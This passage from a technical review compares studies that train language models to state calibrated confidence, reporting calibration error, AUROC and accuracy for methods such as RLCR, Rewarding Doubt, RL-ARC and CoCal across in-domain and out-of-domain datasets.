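| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | ECE | Brier score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and calibration | yes | 0.21 | 0.21 | 300 |
| Correctness and calibration | no | 0.26 | 0.26 | 179 |
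| Correctness only | yes | 0.39 | 0.41 | 221 |
| Correctness only | no | 0.46 | 0.46 | 142 |

The calibration reward lowers ECE by 0.18 when the model writes an analysis and by 0.20 when it doesn't. Writing an analysis lowers ECE by 0.05 with the reward and by 0.07 without it. The reward's effect is therefore about three times as large, and neither effect depends much on the other.

The smaller effect still matters in practice, because without the analysis, RLCR's Brier score of 0.26 is no better than the score from always stating 50% confidence. Dropping the analysis saves 40% of the tokens, but the confidence loses most of its usefulness in new domains.

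This test removed the analysis only after training, and the RLCR model had written one throughout training. A model trained without the analysis might learn to do its checking in the main reasoning, or it might learn worse calibration from the start.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analysis contains information that helps predict correctness. They trained some classifiers on RLVR's output for modified HotpotQA questions and others on RLCR's output with the confidence deleted. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers that read RLCR's output did better. At 7 billion, the two did about equally well. The analysis apparently helps small classifiers by spelling out signs of error that a large classifier can find in the solution itself.

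The choice of scoring rule made little difference to transfer. With the log score instead of the Brier score, RLCR had the same out-of-domain ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.67.

### Repeats on other models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training on two more models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

| Starting model | HotpotQA ECE, RLVR → RLCR | Out-of-domain ECE, untrained | Out-of-domain ECE, RLVR → RLCR | Out-of-domain AUROC, RLVR → RLCR |
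|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.71 |

Calibration improves out of domain for all three models. Qwen3-8B's ECE remained high on HotpotQA but was the lowest of the three on the new datasets. It started with higher accuracy on those datasets than the other two models, and even after RLVR it had some ability to rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct. Its Brier score of 0.17 is clearly below the 0.23 it would get by always stating its average accuracy. The margin is small for OLMo-2, at 0.22 against 0.25.

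Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), an independent group, got less favorable results in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. They trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with RLCR on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, as a baseline for their own method, and tested the models on TriviaQA, MS MARCO (web-search questions) and NQ-Open (open-domain factual questions).

| RLCR model | HotpotQA ECE | TriviaQA ECE | MS MARCO ECE | NQ-Open ECE | Average AUROC on the last three |
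|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Mistral | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The calibration errors on TriviaQA are close to Damani and colleagues' 0.06, and the AUROCs are almost the same as theirs. The error on HotpotQA itself is far higher than 0.03. The models got only 21% to 30% of those questions right, compared with 62% in the original experiment, so the two versions of the task must have differed considerably in difficulty or grading.

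Yu and colleagues measured the untrained models' confidence by sampling several answers to each question and grouping them by meaning, rather than by asking the models to state it. Confidence was higher when most answers fell into one group. On the three new datasets, this sampled confidence had an average ECE of 0.13 for Llama, 0.24 for Qwen and 0.18 for Mistral, compared with 0.16, 0.19 and 0.17 for RLCR. It also ranked answers better than RLCR's confidence did, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.77. RLCR's large advantage is therefore over an untrained model's *stated* confidence. A user with enough compute to ask each question several times may get equally good confidence without calibration training.

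### From trivia to multiple choice and medicine

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with *Rewarding Doubt*, their log-score method, which trains only the confidence. They tested it on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Both test sets are multiple-choice, so the answer format changed along with the subject. They compared the trained model's confidence with the untrained model's stated confidence and with a probe trained on TriviaQA.

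| Test set | ECE, untrained | ECE, probe | ECE, *Rewarding Doubt* | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, probe | AUROC, *Rewarding Doubt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-domain) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| MedQA | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The results resemble RLCR's. A probe that matches the trained model's calibration in-domain does much worse on other datasets, and ECE again does not improve on CommonsenseQA. The drop in ECE from 0.45 on MedQA is less impressive than it looks. The model answers 63% of TriviaQA questions and 52% of MedQA questions correctly, so always stating 63% confidence would also give an ECE of 0.11 on MedQA. On CommonsenseQA, where it answers 72% correctly, always stating 63% would give 0.09, far better than the 0.29 it achieved. As with RLCR, the main evidence for transfer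 is AUROC, which rose on both datasets but stayed well below its in-domain value of 0.86.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested a smaller change of task, from single-answer questions to QAMPARI, where questions have many correct answers and the model states a confidence for each one it gives. Training on single-answer questions reduced ECE on QAMPARI from 0.53 to 0.18 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.66. Training on QAMPARI itself resulted in an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.73, so training on the simpler task produced most of the calibration gain and about half of the gain in ranking.

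In Yu and colleagues' experiment, *Rewarding Doubt* trained on HotpotQA had a higher out-of-domain AUROC than RLCR for all three models (0.74 to 0.77) and a lower ECE for two of them. This seems to contradict Damani and colleagues' finding that calibration transfers worse when only the confidence is trained. But the Mistral model's average accuracy on the new datasets fell from 49% to 31%, which should not happen if the answers stay fixed. Yu and colleagues' version may have let the answers change. If so, some of its good scores could come from wrong answers given with low confidence, which improve both measures.

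### From factual questions to school mathematics

The studies so far score confidence against whether each answer was right. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a model to predict how much its own answers vary. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another factual dataset. They prepared a target for each question in two steps.

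The model answers the question several times, and an embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarities between the answers form a matrix. The eigenvalues *λ* of this matrix, scaled to add up to 1, give the entropy −Σ *λ* ln *λ*. If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If *N* answers have nothing in common, each eigenvalue is 1/*N* and the entropy is ln *N*.

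Second, Platt scaling converts the entropy into a probability of error. It fits an S-shaped curve to questions with graded answers, mapping each level of entropy to the share of questions at that level that the model gets wrong. During reinforcement learning, the model is given a question and its fixed answer, writes a sentence or two of reflection, and outputs an uncertainty estimate. The reward is 1 minus the distance between the estimate and the target, with distances below 0.05 counted as 0.05. After training, the model needs only one response to produce an uncertainty estimate.

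Jenane and colleagues trained a second model with the Brier score for comparison, and tested both on GSM8K.

| Method | Factual questions, ECE | Factual questions, AUROC | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reflection first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

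On GSM8K, the Brier-trained model's ECE was no better than the untrained model's, and it was worse than the untrained model's with the same reflection prompt. But its AUROC rose to 0.67, equal to the entropy-trained model's, so the two trained models separated right answers from wrong ones equally well and differed only in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. The model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA showed the same pattern on GSM8K. Its ECE was only slightly better than the untrained model's (0.20 against 0.22), but its AUROC was much higher (0.74 against 0.52).

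However, the Brier baseline differs from RLCR in that it has no bonus for correct answers, and Jenane and colleagues update only a small set of added weights. They also say GRPO uses group-normalized rewards. If this includes dividing by the standard deviation, it would push the Brier model's confidence to extremes, since all responses in a group share one fixed answer and one outcome. The model's in-domain ECE of 0.16 is consistent with this. The entropy-based reward avoids the problem because its target is a probability rather than a single right-or-wrong outcome.

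The ECE of 0.03 on GSM8K is the lowest out-of-domain result in any of these studies, but it comes from one model on one dataset. The level of confidence the model learned from factual questions may have happened to match its accuracy on GSM8K. Tests on datasets much harder and much easier than the training questions would show whether the model adjusts its confidence, but Jenane and colleagues ran neither.

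### Three factual datasets tested against each other

Confidence can transfer well or badly even between factual datasets, depending on the pair. *CalibraRL* (October 2026) describes models that receive five retrieved Wikipedia passages with each question and may reply "I don't know". Confidence is the average probability of the words a model generates, and the model never states a number. The reward for an answer is 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, minus half the squared difference between confidence and outcome. The reward for abstaining lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and is higher when the model's other attempts at the question mostly fail.

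The cross-dataset test uses effective reliability, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with abstentions counting as zero. This does not measure calibration either. The table gives the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the tested dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −9.1 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
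| HotpotQA | −11.6 | −1.4 | 5.1 |

Training on TriviaQA gave about four fifths of the possible improvement on Natural Questions and about three fifths on HotpotQA, where the model still gave more wrong answers than right ones. This fits the idea that transfer weakens as the task changes, because TriviaQA and Natural Questions ask for facts usually found in a single passage, while HotpotQA requires combining facts from several. Models trained on Natural Questions or HotpotQA scored above zero on the two datasets they were not trained on. For TriviaQA this shows little, since even the untrained model scores 27 there.

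These scores reflect both better answers and better decisions about when to answer, so they are only indirect evidence about confidence. They do measure whether the model abstains when it should, which matters to users.

### How many answers a user could accept

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) tests RLCR's stated confidence in a similar way. Suppose a user accepts only answers above some confidence threshold and wants at most 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong. When RLCR was trained on HotpotQA and tested on other datasets, the user could accept answers to 12.3% of the questions. Damani and colleagues measured 56% accuracy for RLCR. With a model of that accuracy, the user could accept answers to about 59% of the questions if the model's confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

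The paper's own method, CARE, rewards the model for giving right answers confidence above a threshold and wrong answers confidence below it, with the threshold calculated from a whole set of questions. Training with CARE on HotpotQA raises the share to 23.6%. Both percentages are optimistic for real use, because the threshold is chosen using knowledge of which test answers were right.

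## Transfer from training on mathematics

Confidence learned on mathematics transfers less well than confidence learned on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on Big-Math and tested it on five non-mathematical datasets. The model's average ECE was 0.25, about half RLVR's 0.49, but its AUROC was only 0.60. The HotpotQA-trained model reached 0.68 on its own six test sets.

### RLCR trained on Big-Math

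The last two columns are for the version with the supervised warm-up, in which the model first imitated 500 step-by-step checks of its own solutions.

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | ECE, RLVR → RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, with warm-up | AUROC, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.84 → 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 43% | 0.53 → 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 48% | 0.55 → 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
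| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.43 → 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90% | 0.13 → 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Average | 51% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

RLCR's ECE is low on datasets where the model gets roughly half the questions right, and high on the very hard SimpleQA and the very easy CommonsenseQA. A model that stayed at medium confidence on every subject would produce the same pattern. If RLCR is consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence is about 66% on SimpleQA and 56% on CommonsenseQA, so it is more confident on the harder dataset. The same calculation for the HotpotQA-trained model gave 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA.

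The average Brier score is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence. The HotpotQA-trained model scored 0.21, better than this baseline.

RLCR also has little advantage here over a separately trained classifier. The squared-error classifier, which scores the RLVR model's solutions, has the same Brier score as RLCR (0.28), an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57. SimpleQA lowers the classifier's ECE because most answers there are wrong and the classifier gives them low confidence. On the other four datasets, its ECE averages about 0.3, compared with 0.18 for RLCR.

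Part of the warm-up's apparent improvement in ECE and AUROC comes from a fault. Damani and colleagues found that the warmed-up model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Such a number is probably easy to recognize as wrong, which would raise AUROC. The fault also lowered accuracy, bringing it closer to the model's medium confidence, which would lower ECE. With the prompt that told the model not to put arbitrary numbers in its answers, its ECE was 0.21 and its AUROC was 0.62, better than plain RLCR by only 0.04 and 0.02.

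### SimpleQA after mathematics training

SimpleQA is a hard test of transfer because small models rarely know its obscure facts and can't work them out by reasoning. Three studies have tested mathematics-trained models on it. All the runs below used RLCR's reward, which Wu and colleagues derived by averaging over abstention thresholds. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that does not sort answers into groups.

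| Study | Model | Accuracy after training | ECE, untrained → trained | AUROC, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 0.81 → 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 0.81 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled) | 12% | 0.75 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.62 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 11% | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6% | 0.82 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.70 |

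Calibration error ends up close to 0.5 in every run. The models answer at most 12% of the questions correctly, and assuming they are overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence is between 52% and 66%. Training greatly reduced their confidence, but it is still far too high for their accuracy.

Only Wu and colleagues' model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They conclude that they trained a transferable "meta-skill" and that calibration can be learned independently of factual knowledge. They compare the model with much larger models from 2025.

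| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 31% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 49% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | 30% | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, calibration-trained | 6% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO critic | 3% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
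| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The small model's calibration error matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's but is much higher than Grok-4's, although Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both. The small model and Gemini also behave very differently despite their matching errors. Gemini is nearly certain of every answer and gets about half of them right, while the small model is about 50% confident on average and gets almost all of them wrong.

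Calibration error doesn't show whether the small model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, because low confidence alone reduces the error on a test this hard. A model that always stated 0% would have an error of 0.06, the lowest in the table, even though it gave every answer the same confidence. Always stating 50% would give an error of 0.44, slightly better than the trained model's, and a Brier score of 0.25, also better than the trained model's 0.34.

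The evidence for a transferable skill is therefore the AUROC, because a model that always reports the same confidence can't score above 0.5. AUROC rose substantially, from 0.56 to 0.70, which puts the small model ahead of Gemini and Grok-4 but behind the other models.

Wu and colleagues also calculate the ratio of right to wrong answers that remain when the model abstains below a confidence threshold, totaled over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence *q* is kept at a fraction *q* of the thresholds, so abstaining improves the ratio by a factor equal to the average confidence in right answers divided by the average confidence in wrong ones. For the trained model this factor is 1.5, which implies average confidence of about 76% in right answers and 50% in wrong ones. Abstaining in this way would leave about 11 wrong answers for every right one, instead of 16.

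It is less clear that the calibration reward caused the improvement, because Wu and colleagues give no SimpleQA result for stated confidence after ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. On three sets of competition problems, ordinary training alone produced between 38% and 54% of the AUROC gain. It might not have helped on SimpleQA, though, since RLVR lowered out-of-domain AUROC for all three of Lee and Lee's models.

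The model's weakness may also have made self-assessment easier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can be easier for very weak models and is hardest near 50% accuracy. They argue that AUROC allows a fair comparison because it does not depend on average accuracy. Changing the share of right answers does not by itself alter AUROC, but if a model gets only the most famous facts right, its few right answers may be easy to tell from its wrong ones. Lee and Lee's Qwen3-8B, trained with the same reward, had 11% accuracy and showed no improvement. The skill may transfer for some models, but one successful run does not show that it generally does.

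Wu and colleagues also tested the critic, the separate model that predicts the reward in PPO, as a source of confidence. Its prediction at the end of a response can serve as a probability of being correct, so the reasoning model does not have to write one down. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the critic's calibration error was 0.06, compared with 0.18 for stated confidence. In the new domain of SimpleQA, the critic's probabilities were far too high, and its calibration error was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for stated confidence. It could still rank answers there, with a slightly higher AUROC than stated confidence.

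### Penalizing confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee try to improve transfer by having the model judge its reasoning as well as its answer. In their method, RL-ARC, the model states a confidence *r* that its reasoning is sound and a confidence *q* that its answer is right. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty:

right answer: 0.4(*q* − *r*)²

wrong answer: 0.15*r*²

Suppose the model states 90% confidence in its answer and 50% in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the mismatch reduces the reward from the 0.99 that RLCR would give to about 0.93, which discourages high confidence in an answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls from −0.81 to about −0.85, which discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error. No grader checks the reasoning during training, so the model learns about the quality of the reasoning only from whether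 the final answer was right.

The penalties also make the reward slightly improper. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 47% for the answer and 34% for the reasoning. The optimal answer confidence is never more than three percentage points below the true probability, and this understatement helps a model that is otherwise overconfident.

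Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math and tested them on SimpleQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open, HotpotQA, GPQA and StrategyQA. StrategyQA's questions require several unstated steps of reasoning.

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
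| Llama-8B (distilled) | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC lowers ECE for all three models, but only Qwen3-8B ranks its answers better than it did under RLCR. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC stays at 0.54, hardly above guessing, and on SimpleQA it falls to 0.45. RLCR raises the untrained models' AUROC by at most 0.03. A model that always gave its average accuracy as its confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.25. RLCR does worse than this baseline on all three models, and RL-ARC clearly beats the baseline only on Qwen3-8B, with 0.23.

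Lee and Lee tested each penalty alone on Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty on wrong answers lowered ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty on right answers left it at 0.21. In theory, a model facing only the wrong-answer penalty could avoid it by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning, without changing its confidence in the answer. Calibration improved anyway, which suggests that lowering the first confidence tends to lower the second. Out-of-domain ECE also depended on the penalty weights, ranging from 0.16 to 0.20 across six settings, and the worst setting was no better than RLCR.

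Lee and Lee also shuffled the trained model's confidence values at random among its answers, which raised ECE only from 0.16 to 0.19. The increase supports their claim that RL-ARC does more than widen the range of confidence values, but the additional effect on ECE is small. RLVR's ECE on the same test sets is 0.50, so the shuffled values keep about nine tenths of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore comes from stating lower confidence, regardless of which answers receive it.

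### A companion that learns from the training run

RLCR and RL-ARC train one model both to answer and to state its confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces CoCal, which trains the answering model with ordinary RLVR and uses a small companion network to estimate confidence.

During RLVR, the answering model produces many responses, and a program marks each one right or wrong. CoCal saves the model's internal activity for each response, taken from the last layer at the final word and averaged over the whole response. The companion, a four-layer network, learns to predict correctness from this activity, with squared error as its loss. It trains on the responses in the order the model produced them, so it learns from early mistakes as well as later successes. A run of 120 steps, with 256 questions per step and eight responses per question,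 produces 245,760 responses.

Ni and colleagues tried two training targets. The binary target is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The group target is also 0 for a wrong response, but for a right response it is the fraction of the eight attempts that were right, so a lucky success gets a lower target than a reliable one.

They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of factual questions: SQuAD, WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, MuSiQue and PopQA.

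| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, after RLVR | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Stated, after DCPO | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Agreement among ten responses | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Same network, trained after RLVR (group target) | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| CoCal (group target) | 0.10 | 0.73 |

RLCR's average confidence was 60% on five mathematics sets and 62% on the factual ones, although its accuracy fell from 54% to 31%. The companion's average confidence fell from 59% on mathematics to between 33% and 44% on SQuAD, WebQuestions and ComplexWebQuestions.

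Even so, the ECE of 0.10 is only slightly better than a constant confidence would have achieved. Accuracy on the five factual sets ranged from 11% to 57%, and stating 32% for every answer would have given an average ECE of about 0.12, though choosing 32% would have required graded answers. The AUROC of 0.73 is stronger evidence. Agreement among ten responses ranks answers about equally well, but it requires generating all ten, while the companion adds 0.2 milliseconds to a single response.

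CoCal transferred better than the linear probe that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, which reached an out-of-domain AUROC of only 0.53. Part of the difference seems to come from learning from responses produced throughout the RLVR run. Ni and colleagues compared CoCal with a network of the same design that was trained after RLVR on the same number of responses, all from the finished model. That network's AUROC was 0.65, about 0.07 lower than CoCal's. The run's responses contain more errors than the finished model's, which may help reduce overconfidence, but Ni and colleagues note that the two sets of responses also differ in other ways.

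The companion also needs the response as input. A version given only the question had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.27 on the factual sets.

Ni and colleagues also used mathematics questions to test whether a companion trained on one model works on others. A companion trained on one stage of the run worked almost as well at other stages, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.89. On models trained with DCPO, its confidence estimates were better than the models' own stated confidence at all three stages tested. On RLCR models, its advantage was clear after 40 steps but became inconsistent later, perhaps because learning to write about uncertainty changes the model's internal activity. All these models began as Qwen3-8B, so the experiment shows transfer between versions of one model. The companion can't be used on Qwen3-14B without changes, because that model's internal activity has more dimensions.

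CoCal requires access to the model's internals, so outside users cannot apply it to most commercial models. It also does not change the confidence the model states, so a user who asks the model how sure it is will still get an overconfident answer.

### Mathematics compared with factual questions

The averages for mathematics-trained and HotpotQA-trained models come from different but overlapping sets of test datasets. Damani and colleagues tested both of their Qwen2.5-7B models on SimpleQA, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA. Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and on HotpotQA, and they tested both models on SimpleQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and GPQA. The averages for RLCR on each study's shared datasets are as follows.

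| Study | Trained on | ECE | ECE without SimpleQA | AUROC | AUROC without SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | mathematics | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Lee and Lee | mathematics | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee | HotpotQA | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Training on HotpotQA gives the lower ECE in both studies, but almost all of that advantage comes from SimpleQA. Its modest advantage in AUROC, between 0.03 and 0.06, remains when SimpleQA is left out. The two studies' results differ by about as much, even with the same model, method and training subject, so the details of a training run may matter as much as its subject.

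A model may learn to rank its mathematics answers better from HotpotQA training than from mathematics training. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the HotpotQA-trained model had an AUROC of 0.72 on MATH-500 and 0.74 on GSM8K, while the mathematics-trained model had 0.67 and 0.63. The training subject may not be the reason, because the models also differed in accuracy on these problems and only the HotpotQA prompt asked for specific uncertainties. The warm-up raised the mathematics model's AUROC to 0.81 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on GSM8K. In Lee and Lee's runs, the average AUROC on the same two sets was nearly equal, at 0.58 after mathematics training and 0.56 after HotpotQA training.

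Results for Qwen3-8B show how much ECE depends on the test sets. After RLCR training on mathematics, Lee and Lee measured an ECE of 0.22 on datasets where the model got 51% of the questions right, and Ni and colleagues measured 0.35 where it got 31% right. The AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.66 and 0.67. Wang and colleagues' run, tested on different datasets, had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.69. When Damani and colleagues trained the same model on HotpotQA, it had an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.71, but it also got 66% of the test questions right. Its lower ECE could come entirely from easier questions, so the remaining evidence for training on factual questions is that its AUROC was 0.02 to 0.05 higher.

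## What happens to accuracy, and how to protect it

RLCR usually lowers accuracy a little on the kind of question used in training. In all ten comparisons below, its in-domain accuracy is lower than RLVR's, by less than a point in five and by 7.4 points in the worst. On other kinds of question, RLCR is more accurate than RLVR in five of eight comparisons.

| Study and model | Trained on | In-domain: untrained | RLVR | RLCR | Out-of-domain: untrained | RLVR | RLCR |
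|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Damani and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 16.4% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 61.1% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 62.8% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
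| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 39.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 45.4% | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 41.2% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 43.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 55.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B (distilled) | mathematics | 33.2% | 59.5% | 52.1% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 42.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 49.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% | – | – | – |
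| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | code | 44.2% | 51.4% | 48.2% | – | – | – |

Most of the in-domain gaps are too small to be meaningful individually. The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about three points, and 62.1% and 63.0% are indistinguishable. But the gap has the same sign in all ten rows, and Tan and colleagues' small models also lost between 0.3 and 2 points under RLCR, excluding one run with many format errors. The loss of accuracy is probably real, though small in most runs.

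About five of the 7.4 points of accuracy lost on the distilled Llama-8B come from AMC23, a contest with only 40 problems, where accuracy was 70% with RLVR and 45% with RLCR. Lee and Lee give each test set equal weight in their average, so those 40 problems count as much as the 1,319 in GSM8K. If every problem counts equally, the loss is about three points.

Lee and Lee's other runs suggest how much accuracy can vary for minor reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six weightings of the RL-ARC penalties, and its accuracy on mathematics ranged from 54.1% to 57.6%, with no clear pattern. RLVR's 56.9% and RLCR's 54.8% both lie within that range. The comparison was otherwise fair, since every method used the same hyperparameters.

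In Ma and colleagues' mathematics comparison, the accuracy gap between RLVR and RLCR depends on whether the RLVR model must also state its confidence. The RLVR model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, which it had not been trained to do. The RLCR model scored 56.5% while stating its confidence, about four points below RLVR's first score and one point below its second.

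### Gains and losses in other domains

The out-of-domain averages hide some large changes on particular datasets.

| Model and training | Tested on | Untrained | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | MATH-500 | 47% | 39% | 45% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | GSM8K | 74% | 80% | 86% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | MATH-500 | 45% | 30% | 33% |
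| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | GSM8K | 73% | 49% | 66% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | GPQA | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | GPQA | 37% | 48% | 40% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | NQ-Open | 49% | 33% | 49% |

In both studies, models trained on HotpotQA with RLCR were better at mathematics than those trained with RLVR. The two mathematics datasets account for nearly all of RLCR's average lead in Damani and colleagues' experiment. HotpotQA needs little working, so RLVR may have taught the model to reason too briefly. On the new datasets, the RLVR model's responses were shorter than the RLCR model's even when the latter left out its written analysis, and the RLCR model was just as accurate without the analysis as with it.

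Training on mathematics has the opposite effect on GPQA, the advanced science questions. In both studies, RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy there by about ten points, while RLCR raised it by only three or four. The difference appeared again after a new training run, but both studies used the same 448 questions, so we don't know whether it would hold for other science questions.

RLVR can also make a model less accurate than it was before training, as it did in three of Lee and Lee's four runs. Qwen3-8B lost 16 points on NQ-Open's factual questions after RLVR on mathematics, while RLCR left its accuracy on them unchanged. Llama-8B fell below its starting point under both methods. A developer who compares RLCR only with RLVR would miss such losses, because RLCR can beat RLVR and still leave the model less accurate than the original.

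### What the theorem leaves open

RLCR's theorem is about the best possible policy. It shows that among answers with calibrated confidence, the one most likely to be right gets the highest expected reward. Training has to find that policy from a limited number of samples, starting with a poorly calibrated model.

RLCR can hinder accuracy because its incentive to answer correctly is weaker when the model states low confidence. If the model states 20%, the reward for a right answer is only 0.4 higher than for a wrong one, compared with 1 under RLVR. Both rewards still favour the right answer, as the theorem requires, but with a limited number of training steps, the model may improve less under RLCR on questions where its confidence is low.

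Accuracy can also suffer because training applies a single advantage to the whole response, so a good solution with a badly chosen confidence gets less reinforcement than it should. This averages out over enough samples, but it adds noise to what the model learns about solving problems.

The theorem also covers only questions that the reward scores. It doesn't predict how a model trained on mathematics will perform on GPQA, because the reward never scored GPQA answers during training.

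The correctness and calibration parts of the reward both rose smoothly throughout training in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run, so the two goals did not obviously conflict.

### The argument for a gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues propose a deeper cause for the trade-off. They argue that, for an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy and the update that improves calibration point in opposing directions. Their argument concerns a single question to which the model can give many responses. Let *A* be the chance that a response is right and *C* the average confidence over all responses.

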